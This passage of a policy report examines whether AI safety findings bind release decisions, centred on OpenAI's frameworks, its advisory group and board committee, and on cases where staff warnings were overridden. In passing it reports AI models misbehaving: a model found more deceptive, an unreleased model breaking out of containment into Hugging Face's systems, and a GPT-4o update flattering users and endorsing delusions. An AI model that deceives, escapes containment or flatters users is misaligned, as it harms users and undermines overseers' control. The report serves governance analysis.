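# What happens when AI safety findings are advisory rather than binding on deployment

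## What makes a safety finding advisory, and how can we tell whether it was heeded?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and often outside specialists test the model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in its safeguards. They check, for instance, whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into well-defended computers on its own. Their conclusions are called safety findings. A finding may be just a test result or a recommendation, such as holding the release until engineers repair a filter.

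A finding is advisory if whoever decides on release may set it aside without breaking the law or the company's procedures. It is binding if it blocks the release or places conditions on it until the company meets a stated requirement or a separate body lifts the restriction. Most findings at AI companies are advisory. At OpenAI, for example, a review group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

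There is a reasonable case for keeping safety findings advisory. The tests are uncertain, each evaluator has only part of the relevant information, and someone has to be responsible for the whole decision. The trouble is that this person is usually also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.

### From the end of training to release

In this hypothetical example, a company has just finished training a model called Larch. The steps Larch goes through follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards those capabilities require. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

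For each of these, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold would open a new route to such harm. In biology, a model is High if it would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological threat, and Critical if it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

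An evaluator is anyone who tests a model or judges its risks, before or after release, whether or not the company employs or pays them. The first findings about Larch come from the company's own evaluators, who run automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance. To estimate what a determined attacker could get Larch to do, they test a variant that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats even that score as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

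The scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's internal review group. SAG judges from all the evidence whether the model has reached a threshold, so a score that crosses a mark does not decide this by itself. If the members are unsure, they can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm.

By this time, Larch may already be in use by the company's own staff and systems, which counts as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions at each stage. So a finding that arrives well before the public launch can still be too late for internal deployment.

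Outside testers often evaluate a model shortly before its launch. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses how people might misuse AI in biology, lists its testing dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to the OpenAI model on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later.

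SecureBio kept control of its own methods, which is a large part of what makes an evaluation independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as freedom to choose methods, interpret results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing. It adds that evaluators need the means to repeat their tests and keep working over time. Its main point is that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give anyone authority over how it is designed or run. Authority over the release goes further still, and an evaluator can be fully independent without having any.

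Next the company writes up Larch's safeguards, covering how serious harm could happen, which measures are meant to prevent it, how well each works and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose others. An executive then decides, and the board may review or reverse the decision. At launch the company publishes a system card, which reports its safety tests and its reasons for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on internal deployment, on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. For most outsiders, this company-written document is the main account of what the evaluators found.

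### How much force a finding can have

Suppose an evaluator reports that Larch, with its filters off, gives a novice real help with a known pathogen. What happens next depends partly on what the rules require the decision-maker to do with the report.

| Force of the finding | What the decision-maker must do before release |
|---|---|
| Published only | Nothing |
| Must be considered | Read or hear it |
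| Must be answered in writing | Record the reasons for going ahead |
| Blocks release until resolved | Meet a stated requirement, such as passing a repeat test |
| Carries a veto | Get the agreement of the evaluator or another body, which can refuse |
| Enforced by law | Comply, or face a regulator or a court |

A safety finding is advisory if it requires at most a written answer from the company. It is binding, at least on paper, if it triggers a block or a veto. A block lifts when the company meets the requirement, while a veto lasts until the person who holds it agrees to lift it.

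Real arrangements do not always sit neatly in one row. Under the Preparedness Framework the advisory group may seek opinions from independent experts, and those opinions then form part of the evidence it reviews, so the group must consider them. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, it undertakes to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. That comes close to an answer in writing, though nobody has to reply to a particular objection. For a finding that blocks, there is the alignment evaluation that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes as a blocking step before internal use. (Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developers intend.)

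A duty to give written reasons produces a document that a board member, a journalist or a court can later compare with what happened.

### Rules that look binding and are not

Much of the language in safety frameworks is mandatory. OpenAI says that a model at the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. In the governance framework, it commits to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. On their own, these commitments imply that a bad enough finding stops the launch.

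A safety finding takes effect only if OpenAI agrees that it is serious enough. The company's governance framework specifies the scale of harm (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but not the probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI decides that case by case. It also reviews its own framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has departed from the European code, it writes its own plan to correct this.

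The company can also change the rule. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework a "living document", and the advisory group recommends amendments while the leadership makes the final decision, as with releases. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked dangers on the ground that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. An evaluator who then found the next model alarmingly persuasive would have had no threshold in that document to cite. The later governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI says that monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests before release.

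In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

The rule for Critical models shows the difficulty best. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself writes that standard, so the halt is less firm than it sounds. OpenAI also said in the same document that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it announced a rewrite after concluding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin,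 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A rewrite does not necessarily weaken the rules. In the same announcement, OpenAI made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing.

A rule can still constrain a company that has the power to amend it. OpenAI promises to take material changes to the governance framework to its board's safety committee and to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. An executive who wants to get around a finding by changing the rule therefore has to do so publicly or break a second promise. How much that deters anyone depends on who is watching. Still, in most cases we can tell whether a finding is advisory by who can lift the stop on deployment. If the person who wants to launch can lift it, the finding is advisory, however firm the wording.

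### Five things that can happen to a warning

Say the evaluator advises the company to hold Larch back until the model itself, and not only the filters around it, refuses to help with pathogens. There are five possible outcomes:

- The company heeds the finding: it fixes the refusals and then releases.
- It partly heeds the finding. Perhaps it limits Larch to vetted customers but leaves the refusals as weak as before.
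- It delays the release to allow for repairs or more tests. A delay buys time, and whether the fix follows is a separate matter.
- It overrides the finding, going ahead against the recommendation without meeting the concern behind it.
- A change in the rule or the model overtakes the finding. The company redefines the threshold, say, or replaces the version that the evaluator tested.

To judge whether a company heeded a safety finding, we need to know what its evaluators recommended as well as what the company decided. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI heeded its evaluators if they had asked for exactly those limits, but only partly heeded them if they had wanted no release at all, and outsiders would see the same decision in either case.

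A developer can heed a warning and still release the model if it fixes the problem first. The most common mistake is to treat any release after a warning as an override. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, one benchmark measured whether the model would help someone get a dangerous DNA order past synthesis companies' screening. With the outer filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The early version sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but kept explaining methods that could work for either. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the benchmark with the filters still off.

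By SecureBio's account, OpenAI fixed the problem SecureBio had raised at the end of October before launching in mid-November. Someone who knew only about the warning and the launch might well have concluded that OpenAI had overridden the finding. The evidence is limited to one benchmark, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault lay in a second line of defence. SecureBio thought that line worth having because attackers can get past filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

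Models also change during testing. In a filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says more than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o, an earlier model, for several months before its launch. They saw snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion. An alarming result from an early snapshot may therefore not apply to the model that customers used.

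To call a release an override, we need to know what the evaluator advised, which version the advice covered, what the company changed afterwards, and whether the decision-maker had seen the advice. Public sources rarely provide all of this information.

### Why the public record is skewed

People outside a company mostly learn that it overrode a safety finding through leaks, lawsuits and accidents. When a company heeds a warning, it fixes the fault and goes ahead with the launch, and the public usually doesn't hear about it. The GPT-6.2 Astra repair became public on December 2, fifteen days after the release, because SecureBio wrote about it.

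Suppose evaluators issue 100 warnings, and companies heed 90 and override 10. If five of the overrides leak and five of the 90 repairs are publicly reported, a reader of the public record would conclude that companies ignore half of all warnings, when they actually ignore one in ten. If fewer overrides leaked, the record could instead understate how often companies ignore warnings, since confidentiality agreements and loyalty keep some overrides hidden for good.

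Companies also choose which restraint to publicise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, presented new safeguards as guiding the pace of the company's work. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. But the announcement followed an accident during testing, in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin notes that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The pause was real and probably expensive, but we can learn little from it about how often OpenAI holds back when there has been no accident to explain.

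Even basic facts, such as whether a safety team still exists, can be hard to establish. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Readers need to know whether an account relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources or on a company's blog.

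More of the quiet cases may become public. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes and for publication, including disclosure periods, so the assessors do not fully control when they publish.

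## Who has the final say under the companies' written rules?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and a committee of the board can stop the release. The safety specialists who review the tests can only advise. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI write their own rules, and companies with similar paperwork may divide authority differently. For example, OpenAI notes that its two main internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, but we can't infer from this who has the final say at Anthropic.

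OpenAI sets out its decision chain in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company has said it is rewriting. Most of the framework dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model.

### From the test report to the decision

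For Larch, the hypothetical new model from the previous section, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives a Capabilities Report with the model's test scores and a Safeguards Report describing its safeguards. SAG weighs the two together and makes its recommendation.

On a few matters, SAG has more than an advisory role. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides, in doubtful cases, whether the framework covers a model. This power is significant because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

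The chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", decides on the release and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

Suppose SAG concludes that Larch's safeguards are too weak. Larch is at the High threshold, so its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But leadership can reject SAG's recommendations, so if the chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI can release Larch and say it followed the rule. An outsider would struggle to prove otherwise, because the framework has no general measure of "sufficiently" and OpenAI chooses a separate pass mark for each safeguard.

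### How independent is the advisory group?

SAG's members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, and the framework does not name them. The chief executive or a delegate appoints them for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. So the person whose launch SAG might oppose chooses its members and can remove a troublesome one by not reappointing them. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experience, which is sensible, but members could rotate just as well if somebody else appointed them.

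SAG is also instructed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". If repairing a filter would reduce risk as much as a six-month delay, SAG should recommend the repair. But the instruction may also make members hesitate to recommend a delay when they are unsure whether a smaller remedy would work.

Leadership can also decide without SAG. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot hold up a launch by failing to reach a view. This helps safety in an emergency. If OpenAI discovered that a released model was helping people make weapons, the chief executive should be able to switch it off without waiting for a committee. But the clause covers launching a model as well as withdrawing one. OpenAI could have required SAG's advice before a release while still letting leadership stop one alone.

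If leadership overrides SAG, there should be a record inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives and SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. If SAG advised against releasing Larch and leadership released it anyway, an engineer who had read the summary would know about the override.

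The public might not learn that SAG disagreed with a decision to deploy. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where it considers them necessary. No clause requires it to disclose that SAG recommended something else. Larch's system card could accurately list leadership's reasons for the release and still omit that SAG was unconvinced.

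### What OpenAI changed after 2023

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) labelled "Beta", had the same basic chain, in which SAG advised, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could overrule them. It also included the filibuster clause in nearly the same words. SAG's findings have been advisory from the start, and the bigger changes are to what the board can see and how OpenAI words the test for release.

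Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, leadership would appoint SAG in consultation with the board. The board would automatically receive appropriate documents, including a monthly report from the preparedness team and a copy of each case that SAG's chair sent to leadership. The 2025 version gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. That right is less useful than receiving documents automatically, because a director who does not know that SAG objected to a launch has no particular reason to request a report.

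OpenAI also promised in 2023 that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under the 2025 version of its rules, it brings in outside testers if it judges that a deployment warrants them and if they are available.

OpenAI also changed its test for release in 2025. It used to grade each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after, and it could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. It dropped the two lower grades and began asking whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI said its old approach of re-running capability tests on the model with its safeguards on was flawed, and that it would instead assess each safeguard more thoroughly.

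This technical point is fair, since a model can refuse every question in a test and still comply with a clever attacker. The old rule was not strictly binding either, because leadership made the final decision on changes to the scores. Even so, an executive would find it harder to defend a launch after a score of "high" than under a standard that calls for an overall judgment.

### The committee that can halt a release

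The strongest check on the chief executive now comes from documents outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until their concerns were addressed.

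A year later, the committee gained some outside backing. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission) controlled by the OpenAI nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because they oversee charities, and they obtained commitments in return for not objecting.

Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and disputes over the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

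The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty applies to the directors, and neither document mentions an executive to whom the chief executive has delegated a launch decision.

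An approval right is stronger than the power to reverse a decision, because the company needs the committee's consent before going ahead. To reverse a decision, the board has to find out about it, disagree and act, possibly after the model is already in use. If the approval right covers every major release, the committee has the final say at OpenAI, rather than the chief executive.

The scope of the right is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The contract that creates the right would presumably settle this, and the coalition wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant wording.

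| | Framework, December 2023 | Framework, April 2025 | Agreements with the states, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | SAG | SAG | No change |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | Committee gains an "effective approval right" on safety and security |
| Who can reverse or stop a release | Board | Board | Committee can halt a release |
| Who appoints SAG | Leadership, consulting the board | Leadership | Not covered |
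| What the board or committee sees | Appropriate documents, unasked | Visibility into processes, and reports on request | Chair receives what company directors receive |
| Must OpenAI record SAG's view? | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| Must it publish a disagreement? | No | No | No |

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions. Kolter also said that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain notes that the details of when and why are missing. Without them, we cannot tell whether the committee was backing up a warning from SAG or had spotted something that SAG missed.

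The coalition doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI closely. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The coalition also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee may have help or information that outsiders don't know about. But if it sees only management's account of a model, its approval right is a weak safeguard.

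The two boards also overlap almost completely. In September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the agreements required a second within a year of the restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since announced that Paul Christiano is joining its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety in government. The appointment should meet the requirement if Christiano stays off the company's board, and it gives the nonprofit a director who can question the technical evidence directly.

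SAG's findings are still not binding. The committee can halt a launch that SAG supported or allow one that SAG opposed.

### Who decides under the Frontier Governance Framework?

OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Under the newer document, a model "may be approved" if its remaining risk is acceptable, but the text does not identify who approves it. For more detail, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework. SAG's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk, alongside those of outside experts, "as available and appropriate".

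The framework also assigns oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union. The framework does not expressly give that board the power to stop a release.

SAG is one of seven groups or officers who may propose a change to these rules, but OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. The material changes that go to the Safety and Security Committee also go to the Irish board, but only "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them.

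Not For Private Gain calls the governance framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework, partly because it does not make SAG responsible for judging threat models, thresholds and safeguards. The coalition is concerned that the more detailed duties are in the Preparedness Framework, while OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking the governance framework. If OpenAI skipped SAG's review of whether Larch had crossed a threshold, it would breach the Preparedness Framework, but a regulator might find it harder to identify a broken promise in the governance framework.

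### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's rule for adjusting its safeguards after a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability has no counterpart in the 2023 framework. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must ensure that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to validate this.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the extra danger that OpenAI's model adds. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a known pathogen. Strict filters on Larch would then prevent less harm than before, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead, but they would still block biologists with legitimate questions.

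This argument gets stronger as the rival gets more reckless. That is strange for a safety rule, because it makes the condition on overall risk easiest to meet when the world is already most dangerous. The argument also assumes that a second poorly guarded model adds little risk. That could be wrong if the rival's model is hard to obtain, if the two models are good at different steps of an attack, or if the rival repairs its safeguards a month later.

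The promise to stay more protective prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but OpenAI does not specify how much more protective it must remain, so a small margin would satisfy the wording. If several companies adopted similar clauses, each could end up only slightly more protective than the least careful developer and much less protective than it was at the start.

The clause names no special decision-maker, so presumably SAG advises and leadership decides, as usual. The state agreements could matter here because they let the committee demand safeguards even where the thresholds would allow a release.

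Rivals can also affect a decision without OpenAI formally adjusting the level of safeguards it requires. When OpenAI's advisory group (SAG) judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A dangerous release elsewhere could therefore make SAG more willing to accept Larch's safeguards as they stand. OpenAI would not have to announce this publicly, because that duty applies only when it adjusts the required level.

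### Should an executive or an independent body decide?

One argument for letting the chief executive decide alone is that everyone then knows who is accountable. If an independent body must also agree, the executive can point to its approval when something goes wrong, and its members can reply that they relied on what the company told them.

A chief executive can be held accountable for overriding OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only if people can find out about it. Having to explain the override publicly would provide meaningful accountability, but OpenAI's rules allow it to stay inside the company, where most of the people who know about it work for the chief executive. The board does not, but it may have to ask in order to learn about an override.

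Executives can also act quickly when a released model turns out to be dangerous, but a company can also get speed by letting more people stop an activity. OpenAI already does this during training and testing. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and the staff on call do not need the chief executive's permission. For releases, however, leadership can go ahead while SAG is still in doubt.

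A better argument for letting executives decide is that they know more. SAG may know that Larch's filters fail against a certain attack, while the chief executive also knows that the first customers will be a few hospitals, or that a government has asked for help with an urgent threat. Someone also has to weigh the benefits, and an independent reviewer who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for the good a model does might well be too cautious. Yet the chief executive could give SAG or the committee that information before they decide. Knowing more is a reason to hear from the executive, but giving the executive the final say needs a further argument.

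The main argument for an independent veto is that the company has a conflict of interest. A delay hurts the company at once, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people, so even an honest executive will find it easier to believe that the safeguards are good enough. An independent body with its own staff and access to the evaluators would not face the same pressure, though it could still make mistakes and would slow some launches that turned out to be harmless.

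The value of a veto depends on whether the company can undo the release. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a later reversal by the board may limit the damage, at least if the harm appears slowly. But a company cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have downloaded them. Reversing the decision afterwards is then nearly useless, and the case for requiring independent consent beforehand is much stronger.

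## What did companies do when their own staff objected?

In most publicly known cases, the company went ahead despite the objections. The clearest exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 after its own tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. These cases help explain why executives overrule some warnings, but we cannot use them to estimate how often executives listen to their staff.

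Most of the cases involve OpenAI. Its former employees and directors have talked to journalists unusually often, which may explain the imbalance better than any difference in how companies treat their staff.

### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

Before OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, which was building OpenAI's models into its own products. The board was supposed to approve major new models before release, so it formally had a veto, which SAG has never had.

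In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024 that colleagues believed the test used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but still did nothing to stop a wider release.

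As far as the public knows, Microsoft went ahead with the test before the safety board could give any advice, so nobody on the board had advised against it. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors found out about the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour directors' meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

Hagey describes two similar disputes. At a meeting in the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied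 saying so.

The evidence for the India test is now strong, because Microsoft confirmed it. The company first told Roose that the test had used no OpenAI models, then corrected itself, saying that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. The evidence for the two stories about Altman is weaker. They seem to come from people close to the directors' decision to fire him in November 2023, who had reason to remember such episodes unfavourably. OpenAI has generally replied to those directors that an outside law firm reviewed the firing and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, but that finding does not settle what the safety board had approved.

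Microsoft did not need the safety board's cooperation to put the model into Bing. This kind of veto works only if the people who want the launch ask first and someone checks their claim that they did. Toner checked, but only after Altman had told the directors that the approvals existed.

Google had a different problem in 2023, when reviewers who recommended blocking its chatbot Bard said that their director had altered their risk assessment.

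### A launch date set before the tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Members of OpenAI's safety team later told The Washington Post that the company's leaders had set the date in advance and pressed them to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in about a week. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

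OpenAI's leadership kept to its release date for GPT-4o even though employees wanted more time. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the testers had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Their first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to release. According to the newspaper's sources, a later analysis found that it was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed.

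This probably would not have changed the decision. When OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card that August, it rated the model's persuasiveness as barely medium risk, and its rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models. But the leadership did not know on launch day that the error would be so small.

Both newspapers relied on unnamed employees, but several people gave similar accounts and OpenAI conceded part of the story. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the schedule had been tight and OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The complaint covers only part of the testing, since outside red-teamers had been working on GPT-4o for months.

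Neither newspaper describes a formal recommendation to delay, so their accounts don't support calling this an override. But a fixed launch date can have much the same effect. If testers have a week, they will miss a problem that takes three weeks to find, and the executive can truthfully say that they found no reason to delay.

Within days of the launch, Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team dissolved that month. The testers' complaints do not seem to have got them more time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made the work more efficient.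 That may be true of tests for known dangers, but two weeks later OpenAI released an update with a fault it had no test for.

### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025, OpenAI finished an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It was the latest in a series of changes to the model's personality and helpfulness, and OpenAI expected it to be subtle. Before launch, some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

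These testers are experienced model designers who talk to each new version in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". As far as the public knows, they did not ask for a delay. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but none specifically reported that it had become sycophantic, or too quick to flatter users and agree with them.

Only OpenAI's expert testers had flagged problems with the update. The automated tests came out well, and so did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because the users in the trial liked the model.

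The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. ChatGPT was endorsing people's doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to Georgetown Law, when one user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour's conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

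### Why the numbers won

The people who favoured launching had data to set against the testers' feeling, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Good scores on those checks were therefore no evidence against what the testers had noticed. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

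The user trial was misleading because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added a reward based on such ratings when training this update, and it now thinks that the reward helped make the model more sycophantic. Suppose that 60 in 100 users approve of a flattering answer and only 50 in 100 approve of an honest one. Training on those ratings will push the model towards flattery, and a trial that counts the same ratings will score the model higher as it becomes more flattering, up to a point.

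OpenAI's rules also favoured the launch. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used the results more to track progress than to stop launches. No category in the rules required an executive to delay a launch over a vague worry about personality.

OpenAI had some reason to release the update anyway. Experts who spend days looking for faults will usually find something that bothers them, and if OpenAI held back every update that felt wrong to somebody, it might never release one. We don't know how often its testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out fine. But OpenAI could have held the update for a week and asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, which engineers could have turned into a test. The delay would have done little harm, since the company itself considered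 the update minor.

OpenAI itself reported the warning, and it had no obvious reason to invent a story that made it look worse. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The company disclosed their doubts a few days later, in the longer account, and called the launch "the wrong call". We still do not know who authorised the release, and Georgetown Law lists that and the approval process among its open questions.

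### What OpenAI changed in its review rules

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. Someone must now explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

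On paper, an expert's unease can now stop a release, whereas before executives only had to consider it. The finding is still advisory in practice because OpenAI can lift the block itself. A tester who says that a model feels slightly off can make a better case for stopping the release, but has no more authority to stop it than before.

Georgetown Law could not establish whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Three months after the withdrawal, the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

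### Meta's AI companions and minors

The GPT-4o testers could not say exactly what was wrong. Staff at Meta could, and it did not help them much.

In early 2024, Meta was preparing AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities that users can talk to as friends or romantic partners. Two senior safety officials objected to part of the plan, according to documents New Mexico filed in its child-safety lawsuit against Meta, which Reuters reported in January 2026. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that Meta could not defend offering adults romantic chatbots that portrayed people under 18. Antigone Davis, global head of safety, agreed. Other employees pressed for a control to let parents turn the chatbots off for their children.

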